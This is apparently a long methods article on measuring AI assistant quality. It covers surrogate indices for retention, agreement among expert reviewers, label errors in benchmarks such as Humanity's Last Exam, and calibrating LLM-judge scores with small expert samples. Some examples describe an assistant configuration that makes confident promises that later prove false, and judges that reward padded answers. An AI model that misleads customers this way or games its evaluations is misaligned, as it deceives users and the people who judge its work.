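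In 2020, Facebook and Instagram experimented with feeds that were largely chronological instead of ranked by predicted engagement. Over three months, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. This shows that ranking keeps people on the platform, but time spent alone can't show whether they are better off, and the measures that might show it are much less sensitive. A company that treats retention as its final label could miss harm from dependence for years, because retention rises along with the harm.

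### Predicting retention from the first week

If 60 days is too long to wait, the company can try to predict 60-day retention from what customers do in their first week. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of this kind that uses several early measurements. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the method, first in a 2019 working paper and then in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. It combines data from the experiment with older records. The experiment records each customer's configuration and early behaviour but not yet 60-day retention. The older records contain both early behaviour and 60-day retention, for customers who had neither A nor B.

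Let *S* be a customer's behaviour in the first week and *Y* be 1 if the customer stays for 60 days and 0 otherwise. From the older records the company computes *h*(*s*), the share of past customers with behaviour *s* who stayed. It wants the average of *Y* under A and under B, and the argument takes four steps:

1. Random assignment makes the two groups of customers alike, so the effect of choosing A over B is the average of *Y* on A minus its average on B.
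2. The average on A equals the sum, over each kind of behaviour *s*, of P(*S* = *s* | A) × E(*Y* | *S* = *s*, A). In words, it is the share of A's customers who behave that way multiplied by the share of those who stay.
3. Under *surrogacy*, which is Prentice's criterion again, the configuration gives no further information about who stays once first-week behaviour is known. The company can therefore replace E(*Y* | *S* = *s*, A) with E(*Y* | *S* = *s*).
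4. Under *comparability*, customers in the experiment who behave in a given way stay at the same rate as past customers who did, so E(*Y* | *S* = *s*) equals *h*(*s*).

The predicted retention for A is therefore the sum of P(*S* = *s* | A) × *h*(*s*), and the company can compute both parts after a week. In practice, analysts also compare customers who had similar characteristics before the test. The figures below continue the invented example.

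| Days active in first week | Past customers who stayed 60 days | Share of A's customers | Share of B's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 70% | 28% | 24% |
| One or two | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| None | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| Predicted 60-day retention | | 42% | 40% |

For A, the predicted retention is 0.28 × 70 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.32 × 20 = 42%. The prediction arrives 53 days early and looks far more precise. Actual retention is 0 or 1 for each customer, but the index takes only the values 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so it varies much less. With 1,000 customers in each group, the 95% interval around A's two-point lead is about 0.3 to 3.7 points, compared with −2 to 6 for retention itself. Detecting the lead with 80% power would take about 1,450 customers per group using the index and 9,500 using retention.

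That precision depends on the assumptions. Suppose A's confident promises bring customers back in the first week, but some prove false in the fourth, and only 60% of A's most active customers stay instead of 70%. A's true retention is then 39.2%, below B's. The index still estimates 42% for A and 40% for B, with the same narrow interval. Specialists at the workshop worried about this because a precise forecast that later proves wrong can greatly damage trust in the method.

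A failure of comparability can be harder to notice. A's predicted lead is 2 points because four more customers in every hundred were active on three or more days instead of none, and retention differs by 50 points between those two groups. If part of that difference comes from free time, as in the streaming example, then making a customer more active raises the chance of staying by less than 50 points. If the increase is 20 points, A's true lead is 0.8 points. Analyses of ordinary records can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In Pandora's experiment, more advertising led more listeners to buy an ad-free subscription, but several standard analyses of records without the random assignment suggested that it led fewer to do so.

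Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, describe three ways the method can fail. A hidden factor may affect both early behaviour and the outcome, as free time does. A hidden factor may affect both the outcome and which past customers received something like the treatment. Or the treatment may affect the outcome in a way that isn't reflected in early behaviour, as A's false promises do. Their partial remedy for hidden factors is to use indirect measurements of them, such as test scores from before a job-training programme as a sign of ability. On data from the US programme Job Corps, their estimates came close to the experimental result in cases where the ordinary index was biased. The third problem has no such remedy, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

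### Discounts at *The Boston Globe*

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually direct test of the method, in which the researchers worked with *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 sampled subscribers. The researchers gave subscribers who were likely to cancel a higher chance of selection, but gave everyone some chance. They built an index from six months of revenue and reading in 20 sections of the website, and used it to choose who should get the discount. After 18 months, they compared the index with the revenue the newspaper had actually received.

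An index built on the first month alone gave a noticeably different estimate of the discount's effect. This is unsurprising, because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price. Once the index included the second month, the researchers could not distinguish its estimates from the effect on actual revenue. Rules based on the index for choosing which subscribers to treat beat the existing practice of treating nobody, but rules based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat it.

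They also compared the choices based on the index with those they would have made from actual 18-month revenue. The choices matched for 72% of subscribers, and using the index earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. This rules out very large losses, but a moderate one remains possible. The paper's headline gain of $4–5 million over three years is a prediction from the index, because three years had not passed.

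Yang and colleagues point out that an index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right action, as long as it gets the sign right for each kind of subscriber. A wrong sign loses the benefit of the better action for the subscribers concerned and doesn't affect the rest. A moderately biased index will therefore do little harm if most effects are clearly positive or negative. If many are close to zero, it will lead to the wrong action more often, though each mistake then does less harm.

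### Changes that stay in place

The *Globe*'s discount ended after eight weeks, but a company that ships configuration A intends to leave A in place. The surrogate index doesn't account for this because it relies on older records of customers who kept using the old system after their first week. When applied to A, it therefore predicts what would happen if customers used A for a week and then went back to the old system, and adding more early measurements cannot correct this.

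Suppose 88% of active customers stay from one week to the next on the old configuration and 90% on the new one, and nobody who leaves returns. After eight weeks the old configuration has kept 36.0% of its customers and the new one 43.0%, a gain of 7 points. A surrogate index that uses only the first week multiplies one week at 90% by seven at 88% and predicts 36.8% for the new configuration, a gain of less than one point. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) proves the general result that the index captures the lasting effects of a treatment that stops when the early measurements stop.

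An experiment at Spotify shows how different the two effects can be. The company gave some users personalised podcast recommendations and, according to *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), kept tracking them for about two and a half months in the spring and summer of 2019. The large effects on listening shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Past exposure evidently left little habit behind. This says nothing against the recommendations as a permanent feature, whose benefit might last for as long as users keep receiving them. (Spotify also briefly removed the podcast shelf from the app after the experiment, which may have contributed to the decline.)

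Tran and colleagues propose learning the week-to-week changes under each configuration from the experiment itself and projecting them forward, much as in the calculation above. Their method does not need the older records, but it requires two other assumptions: that a customer's current state contains everything relevant about the past, and that the configuration's effect on these weekly changes stays the same. A novelty effect would violate the second assumption. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in two long WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users, by hiding the later periods and predicting them from the earlier ones. On average, the method reduced bias by about 60% compared with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed a constant effect.

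### The early version of the same metric

Many teams skip all of this and use an *autosurrogate*, the short-run effect on the metric they care about, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, they use the effect on days active in the first two weeks to forecast the effect over six months. Specialists at the workshop broadly agreed that this method is often hard to outperform.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, provide the main public evidence. They studied 200 past Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups. The outcome was the daily average of a metric over 63 days. They predicted it from a weighted sum of the first 14 daily values, and learned the weights either from the same users before the test or from another test in the same part of the product. They then checked whether a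 team would have reached the same verdict (better, worse or no clear difference) on day 14 as on day 63.

The verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. That figure overstates the method's predictive ability, since about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear difference, and a rule that always predicted "no clear difference" would have matched all of those. (The 95% also seems slightly too high. The 14-day results showed no clear difference 86.5% of the time, so the 14-day and 63-day results must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of groups.) The figures for launches are more informative. Of the changes that a team would have launched on the early prediction, 79% also passed on day 63 (the method's *precision*). Of the changes that passed on day 63, the early prediction identified 65% (its *recall*). None of the changes that a team would have launched on the early prediction was significantly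 harmful on day 63.

The researchers argue that faster tests can make up for missing a third of the good changes. At 65% recall, a team needs about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could increase capacity by as much as 300%. This holds if the team has enough further ideas of the same quality and can test them cheaply. A small company with two candidate configurations a year gains nothing from the extra capacity.

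The autosurrogate does well partly because the first 14 days, which it uses, make up 22% of the 63-day average it predicts. The team also doesn't have to work out how clicks or long sessions lead to retention, and can explain the number in one sentence. Workshop participants cared that it was easy to explain, because managers want to know why a forecast moved and tend to distrust one that nobody can explain. The Netflix result is less reassuring about longer horizons, because the study ended at 63 days, when an effect that grew as slowly as Pandora's would still have been far from its final size.

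Some outcomes have no usable early version. A test shorter than a month can't measure monthly activity, and most customers of a travel site won't book a second trip within two weeks. In those cases a team has to combine other signals, and these are noisy. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, work out the consequences when several early measurements all reflect one hidden state, such as satisfaction. If the hidden state has variance σ²(S) and each of *k* measurements adds independent noise with variance σ²(E), an index fitted to them recovers only this fraction of the true long-run effect:

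*k*σ²(S) / [*k*σ²(S) + σ²(E)]

With equal variances, a single measurement recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Noise therefore makes an index understate the effect, whereas free time makes it overstate the effect, and a team usually can't tell which error is larger. More measurements reduce only the noise, and only if their errors are independent, so counting the same visits in five ways won't help much.

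### Learning from past experiments

A company with many finished experiments can also estimate the conversion factor by plotting each experiment's effect on six-month retention against its effect on early activity and fitting a line. Random assignment changed early activity for reasons unrelated to anyone's free time, so the slope should be free of that bias unless the true effects are small compared with the chance error in measuring them.

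Measured effects contain chance error, and the two errors in each experiment are related because they come from the same people. If chance puts a few more enthusiasts in the treatment group, that group will show both higher early activity and higher retention even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose that the true long-run effect is always 0.2 times the true short-run effect, and that the true short-run effects have a variance of 1 across experiments. The errors in the short-run effects have a variance of 4, and their covariance with the errors in the long-run effects is 2. The fitted slope tends towards:

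(0.2 × 1 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.44

This is more than twice the correct value, and adding more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce it. The company can expose the problem by shuffling the treatment labels at random, so that every true effect is zero. The plot will still show a line with a slope of 2/4, or 0.5. Enrolling ten times as many users in each experiment would cut the errors' variance and covariance to a tenth and lower the slope to 0.29, but few platforms have that many users to spare.

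*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) shows how to remove the bias by randomly splitting the users of every experiment into two halves, which have the same true effects but independent errors. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the short-run effects in the two halves and *L*₂ the long-run effect in the second. The estimate is the sum of *S*₁ × *L*₂ over all experiments divided by the sum of *S*₁ × *S*₂. An enthusiast affects the measurements in only one half, so the errors average out of both sums. In the example, the estimate is then 0.2 / 1, the correct value.

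The company has to correct the slope's denominator as well as its numerator. If it used the halves only to fit an ordinary line of *L*₂ against *S*₁, the errors would no longer be related, but the noise in *S*₁ would still inflate the denominator. Each half has only half the users, so the variance of its errors is 8, and the slope would be 0.2 / (1 + 8), or about 0.02. Splitting is easy in practice, since a company only has to store totals for each half when an experiment finishes. The company still needs a large collection of experiments, and early measurements that capture the ways in which the changes affect retention.

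Few companies have such a collection. Sigerson and colleagues note that a team needs at least as many long experiments as its index has early measurements, and many organisations have fewer. Meta is one exception, and in a 2026 case study Day and colleagues used its past experiments in this way, as sources of random variation in early metrics, to build a model that predicts long-run changes in new experiments. A company with only two or three long experiments can't learn a conversion factor from them, but it can check whether its current factor would have predicted their results.

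Like any label, a conversion factor needs to be rechecked for each new kind of change, and it can also fail once teams start to target it. A workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds, in past experiments, that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without the change in users' experience that had made it predictive.

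## Expert review

A specialist who reads the conversation can give a verdict within days and identify the fault, such as a promise that the refund policy doesn't allow, whereas a retention figure takes longer and doesn't identify the fault. The company can rely on these verdicts only if a second competent specialist would usually agree with them, and if reviewers don't favour one configuration for reasons unrelated to its answers.

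### How an audit produces a label

The company in the invented example draws 400 conversations at random from each configuration's logs. These form its *audit sample*, a random set of cases that receive the better label to test the cheap score. Staff then shuffle the 800 conversations and remove anything that shows which configuration produced each one. This *blinding* matters because reviewers who know which version is new may want it to succeed, or may look harder for faults in it.

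Random slips do less harm than favouritism. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict on one conversation in ten, whichever configuration it came from. A true acceptance rate of *p* then appears as 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so B's 9-point lead shrinks to 7.2 points but keeps its sign. If reviewers instead know which conversations are A's and their goodwill adds 10 points to its acceptance rate, A comes out ahead. (Blinding is rarely complete, since a reviewer may learn to recognise a configuration by its length or tone.)

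Reviewers also need written criteria that define a failure and specify what evidence to consult. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) describes a review of 242 conversations between automated voice agents and retail or telecom customers. Three trained annotators scored each conversation using the same definitions given to LLM judges. They read it alongside an ideal version and counted how many turns the agent took to recover each time it misheard the customer. Each conversation took 24 to 36 minutes to review, so only 10 to 15 fit in a working day.

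At least two reviewers should record their verdicts separately before they discuss a case. If the second has already seen the first's verdict, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. When they disagree, someone has to settle the disagreement, a step called *adjudication*. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator instead of taking a majority vote. A vote could overrule the only reviewer who noticed that a quoted price was out of date.

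The company should keep the reviewers' first verdicts and reasons as well as the final label. Repeated disagreement over one criterion usually means its wording is unclear. The record also preserves minority warnings that an average would hide, such as the unease of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o release.

### How much reviewers agree

Two reviewers who both accept most conversations will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two of the company's experts independently read the same 200 conversations:

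| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 100 | 24 |
| First expert rejects | 20 | 56 |

They agree on 156 of the 200, or 78%. The first accepts 62% of conversations and the second 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.62 × 0.60 of the conversations and both reject 0.38 × 0.40, and so agree on 52.4%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

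κ = (0.78 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The correction can be large. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. At that rate, the committees would agree on 62.5% of decisions by chance, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.33.

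A respectable kappa, like a high correlation, doesn't guarantee that a cheap score will identify the better configuration. In the earlier table of the judge's and the experts' verdicts, kappa is 0.53, almost the same as between the two experts here, yet the judge picked the wrong configuration. Kappa is calculated over all the configurations together, so the company should also count the disagreements in each direction for each configuration.

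### Where reviewers overturned a cheaper label

Automatic tests of computer code are among the most trusted cheap scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. Each project has maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to merge into its code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents for 95 of the problems, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

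METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is itself uncertain because it is based on 47 fixes. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's fixes, its adjusted score is 50% of the human standard, but the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

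Maintainers also recorded their main reason for each rejection: the fix didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poorly written. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. Tests don't measure this, so a comparison based on tests alone would tend to favour GPT-5. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between tests and maintainers was widening over time. The study is better evidence about how much of the agents' work was usable than about which agent was best. It covers models released up to late 2025, and each had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments.

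Research papers have no test suite, so a cheap way to score them is often to have another language model review them. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the resulting papers as if for a leading conference. One AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, but the researchers scored the final versions 2 and 1 out of 6 ("reject" and "strong reject").

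Other AI reviewers had been stricter. They rejected the drafts and listed many of the faults that the authors later found, but they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The human experts differed mainly in knowing which faults were fatal. However, the experts did not review blind, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

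The voice-agent study shows how much agreement can depend on the criterion. Singh and colleagues divided the average human score by the average LLM-judge score, so a ratio of 1 means the averages are equal. The ranges below cover two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and three set-ups.

| Criterion | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| User experience | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.53 |
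| Goal achieved despite misheard speech | 0.12–0.27 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 4.0–6.1 | 1.2–1.8 |

The annotator gave lower scores than the judges on goals and higher scores on safety, so no single conversion factor would correct a judge's scores on both. Even a ratio near 1 is only weak evidence of agreement, because two sets of scores can have the same average and still differ on most conversations.

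All the human figures in the table also come from one of the three annotators. This hardly matters for telecom safety, since all three gave scores far above the judges'. It can matter a great deal for goals. In one retail set-up, the annotators' averages were 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.44, so whether GPT-4.1 was too generous or too harsh depends on which annotator it is compared with.

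### When two verdicts are both reasonable

Some disagreement between experts comes from carelessness, and better training can reduce it. But if an assistant offers a small refund that the written policy doesn't quite cover, one careful expert may call it good service and another a breach of the rules. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task *indeterminate* if it can have several correct ratings. Such a case may have no "gold label", the single right answer that teams usually check a judge against.

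They separate three sources of variation: real differences in how people read the task, slips of attention, and the effect of making people pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. For a given case they write:

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

Here *θ* lists the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would endorse each set of answers ("accept" only, "reject" only, or both). The matrix *E* describes their errors, *F* describes how they choose one answer from the set they endorse, and *O* is the share who give each answer.

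With no slips and only two possible answers, the observed acceptance rate is the share of "accept only" opinions plus *f* times the share of "both", where *f* is how often someone who finds both reasonable chooses "accept". The same sum works for the average over many conversations. These figures extend the invented example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "accept" is reasonable | 48% | 61% |
| Both are reasonable | 40% | 20% |
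| Only "reject" is reasonable | 12% | 19% |
| Acceptance rate if *f* is 0.2 | 56% | 65% |
| Acceptance rate if *f* is 0.8 | 80% | 77% |

The row for *f* = 0.2 gives the rates the company's experts reported. The same experts, with the same opinions, would have favoured A if they had been told to accept anything defensible. The preference changes because A produces twice as many debatable replies, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't settle which preference is right.

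Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. A "maybe" option also works if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The company can then decide openly, as a matter of policy, how to count debatable replies, since a bank might count them as failures when a shop would not necessarily do so.

The same problem affects the choice of an LLM judge, since a judge may match the experts' recorded answers partly because it resolves doubtful cases the same way. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. That result comes from one dataset and one criterion. Most existing datasets record only one answer per rater, so a team that wants the fuller answers will usually have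 to collect them itself.

### Mistakes in experts' answers

Experts can also be wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, note that some differences between LLM judges and people reflect human biases, so an LLM judge that disagrees with a person isn't always wrong. Human errors are easier to find on factual questions, because someone can check the answer.

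Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by nearly 1,000 contributors. Its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and offered $500,000 in prizes, as they and the HLE Contributors Consortium report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers didn't have to check each solution in full. They spent a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

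Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to concentrate mistakes, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of those were kept, they would make up 16% of the 13,000.

Estimates of the error rate depend on who checks the answers and how. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had students at leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems, and repeated the exercise on another 200. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and a sample of 200 gives a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. FutureHouse's *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*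 (2025) reports a higher figure for those two subjects, with published research directly contradicting 29% of the text-only answers, give or take 3.7 points.

Part of that gap comes from the rule for settling disputes. In the makers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question, and 25% when one dissenter was enough to mark it wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer.

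*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger revision, approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, because the defects also included faulty notation and poor explanations. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for each question, and a further group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. The remaining 689 questions are still uncertain because experts couldn't agree or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

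Those gains may be overstated, because the team used disagreement with leading models as one sign that a question was faulty. The team would have been less likely to notice a wrong official answer that the models also gave. If all eight models gained about equally, the revision would leave their ranking much the same and matter mainly for judging how close they are to a perfect score.

### Systems that outperform their reviewers

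This problem arose in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), for which theoretical physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. *TheoPhysEval* reports that the best system, GPT-6 Astra with web search and other tools, solved 49. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions, and in every such case the system's answer was right.

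As a system improves, a growing share of its recorded failures will come from errors in the labels. In a support team, for example, a reviewer who remembers last year's refund policy might mark a configuration wrong for applying the current one. Suppose 5% of the experts' answers are wrong, and the system never gives the same wrong answer. If the system errs on 40% of cases, it is right in only 7% of its recorded failures. If it errs on 2%, that share is 71%. A perfect system would score 95%, and one that had learned to repeat the experts' mistakes could score higher.

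Giving reviewers more time, or asking for a second review, helps most when the mistake is an oversight, as in the physics solutions. A second reviewer is less useful if both reviewers learned the same outdated rule. People naturally recheck cases where the system appears to have failed, but if they recheck only those, every correction raises the system's score, while answers they wrongly accepted still count as correct. The company should also send a random sample of accepted conversations back for the same second look.

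Reviewers can also use search engines, code and other AI models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, which examines coding benchmarks, observes that flaws in evaluations have become easier to detect as models improve. Zhai and colleagues drew eight attempts at each question from several leading models and compared them with the official answer. But a reviewer may adopt a model's mistakes along with its reasoning, particularly if that model is related to the one under review. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see a model's argument.

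Where possible, the company can replace the reviewer's opinion with an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether a refund arrived. Chandra and colleagues converted symbolic answers into numbers so that software could compare them. But they later found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and adjusted the marking to allow for the conventions the systems had used.

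Checkable outcomes also have errors. OpenAI notes that tests written for one code change can reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed fixes that failed the tests, but people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests. The maintainers more often rejected code that had passed, and their complaints about style and project standards are hard to turn into a test. In physics, someone must choose a problem before there is an answer to check. Chandra and colleagues found current agents weak at judging which problems are interesting, though they relied on their own experience and couldn't quantify this.

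## Correcting cheap scores with a small sample of better labels

The company with the support assistant has biased judge scores for every conversation and a few hundred expert verdicts at $10 each, which leave a wide margin of error. A standard statistical method uses the experts' verdicts to correct the judge's bias, and the judge's scores for the remaining conversations to make the experts' average somewhat more precise. The result estimates the share of conversations the experts would accept if they read them all, so it can only be as good as their judgment.

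### The calculation for configuration A

The method has five steps:

1. The company scores every case cheaply. The judge reads 10,000 of A's conversations and passes 80%.
2. It draws a random sample and gives each case in it the better label. Experts read 200 of the 10,000, of which the judge passed 160 and failed 40.
3. It calibrates the judge by learning which label to expect for each score. Experts accept 104 of the 160 conversations the judge passed (65%) and 8 of the 40 it failed (20%). (These rates differ a little from those in the earlier table, as they would in a fresh sample.)
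4. It replaces each of the 10,000 scores with the expected label and takes the average: 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.56.
5. It adds the mean *residual* of the labelled sample. A residual is the expert's verdict (1 or 0) minus the prediction, so a conversation that the judge passed and an expert rejected has a residual of −0.65. Here the residuals average exactly zero, because the two rates came from the same 200 conversations, and the estimate stays at 0.56.

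With *S* for the score, *Y* for the better label and *f*(*S*) for the label that calibration predicts, the estimator is:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*S*) + (1/*m*) Σ [*Y* − *f*(*S*)]

The first sum covers all *n* scored cases and the second covers the *m* labelled ones.

A's estimated acceptance rate has fallen from 0.80 to 0.56, a large correction. The gain in precision is small. If σ² is the variance of the experts' verdicts and ρ² is the share of it that the predictions explain, the variance of the estimate is about:

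σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/*m* + ρ²/*n*]

For A, σ² is 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.246. The predictions are either 0.65 or 0.20, so their variance is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.45², or 0.032. This judge therefore explains 13% of the variance. The standard error with the judge is 0.033, compared with 0.035 for the average of the 200 expert verdicts alone. The company would need about 230 expert verdicts to reach 0.033 without the judge. The judge's 10,000 scores cost $100 and save about 30 expert reviews, which would have cost $300.

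The judge's labels help correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose that 85% of the sampled conversations had passed the judge, compared with 80% of all conversations. The experts would have seen too many good conversations, and their plain average would be about 58%. Step 4 weights the acceptance rates of the two groups by their true shares, 80% and 20%, which brings the estimate back to 56%. This can't correct for luck within each group, such as an unusually good set of judge-passed conversations, and for this judge most of the variation is within the groups.

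### Why the sample has to be random

For any prediction rule *f*, the average label over all 10,000 cases equals the average prediction plus the average residual, because each residual is the label minus the prediction. The company knows every prediction but only 200 of the residuals. If those 200 are a random sample, their mean is an unbiased estimate of the average residual, so adding it to the average prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the average label. This holds for a fixed rule however bad its predictions are. If the rule predicted the same label for every conversation, the estimate would be the average of the experts' 200 labels.

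Reading only complaints would bias this estimate, as it would bias the experts' plain average. If experts accepted 40% of the complaints the judge passed and 10% of those it failed, the estimate would be 34%. The residuals would still average zero, so the calculation would not reveal the mistake. A random sample can also stop being random, for example if reviewers skip the longest conversations.

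Cases can have different chances of selection, as long as the company knows each chance and none is zero. To get more reviews of judge failures, for example, it can select them at four times the usual rate. It then gives their residuals a quarter of the usual weight and makes the same adjustment when it fits *f*.

### Isotonic regression and held-out folds

Most judges give a score on a scale, and a pass mark throws away part of what the score tells. Suppose that A's judge scores conversations 60, 70, 80 or 90 and passes those with 70 or more. The 200 expert verdicts might break down like this:

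| Judge's score | Conversations reviewed | Experts accept | Share accepted | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 70 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 52% |
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 52% |
| 90 | 60 | 52 | 87% | 87% |

The acceptance rate dips between scores of 70 and 80, probably by chance. *Isotonic regression* fits the data as closely as possible with predictions that never fall as the score rises. Wherever the higher of two neighbouring scores has the lower average label, it merges the two groups and predicts their joint average for both. It repeats this until no dips remain. Here it merges the 22 acceptances out of 40 with the 30 out of 60, giving 52 out of 100. Merging leaves the total at 112 acceptances, so the average prediction for the sample still equals the average label. The judge's four scores, used in place of pass and fail, explain 22% of the variance and lower the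 standard error to 0.031.

The method needs few labels because it assumes little about the shape of the relationship, but it does assume that a higher score never means a worse answer on average. A judge that gives its top marks to padded answers would break this assumption, and the fitted curve would be flat where it should fall. To handle such cases, Landesberg and Narayan first use a flexible curve to combine the judge's score with other information, such as the length of the answer, into a single index. They then apply isotonic regression to each answer's rank on that index. If the judge often scores long answers above shorter ones of the same quality, the index can correct for it.

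A flexible curve creates a problem for step 5 because it bends towards the labels used to fit it, making its residuals on those cases smaller than they would be on new ones. In the extreme case, where every conversation has a different score and the curve passes through every label, the residuals are all zero and the estimate appears to have no error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training a predictor on the same data used for the correction makes confidence intervals too narrow.

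The usual remedy is to divide the labelled cases into *folds*. With five folds of 40, the company fits the curve on 160 conversations, computes residuals for the 40 it left out, and repeats this for each fold. Every residual comes from a curve fitted without that conversation's label, and every label still contributes to the calibration. Landesberg and Narayan keep all answers to the same prompt in one fold, because one answer gives information about the others. They compute the average in step 4 with a curve fitted to all the labels, which is less noisy.

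### From double sampling to prediction-powered inference

In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein described this approach for yes-or-no labels under the name *double sampling*. A cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample, and an expensive, accurate method also classifies part of it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the approach to the output of any machine-learning model, without assumptions about how the model works. Their version also covers medians and regression coefficients, and they tried it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology.

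In its basic form, *prediction-powered inference* uses the model's output directly as the prediction, without calibration. For configuration A, a judge pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the sample, the judge passed 56 conversations that experts rejected and failed 8 that experts accepted, so the mean residual is (8 − 56)/200, or −0.24. The estimate is 0.80 − 0.24, again 0.56. Its standard error is 0.036, slightly worse than the 0.035 from using the expert labels alone, because treating every pass as a certain acceptance adds more noise than information.

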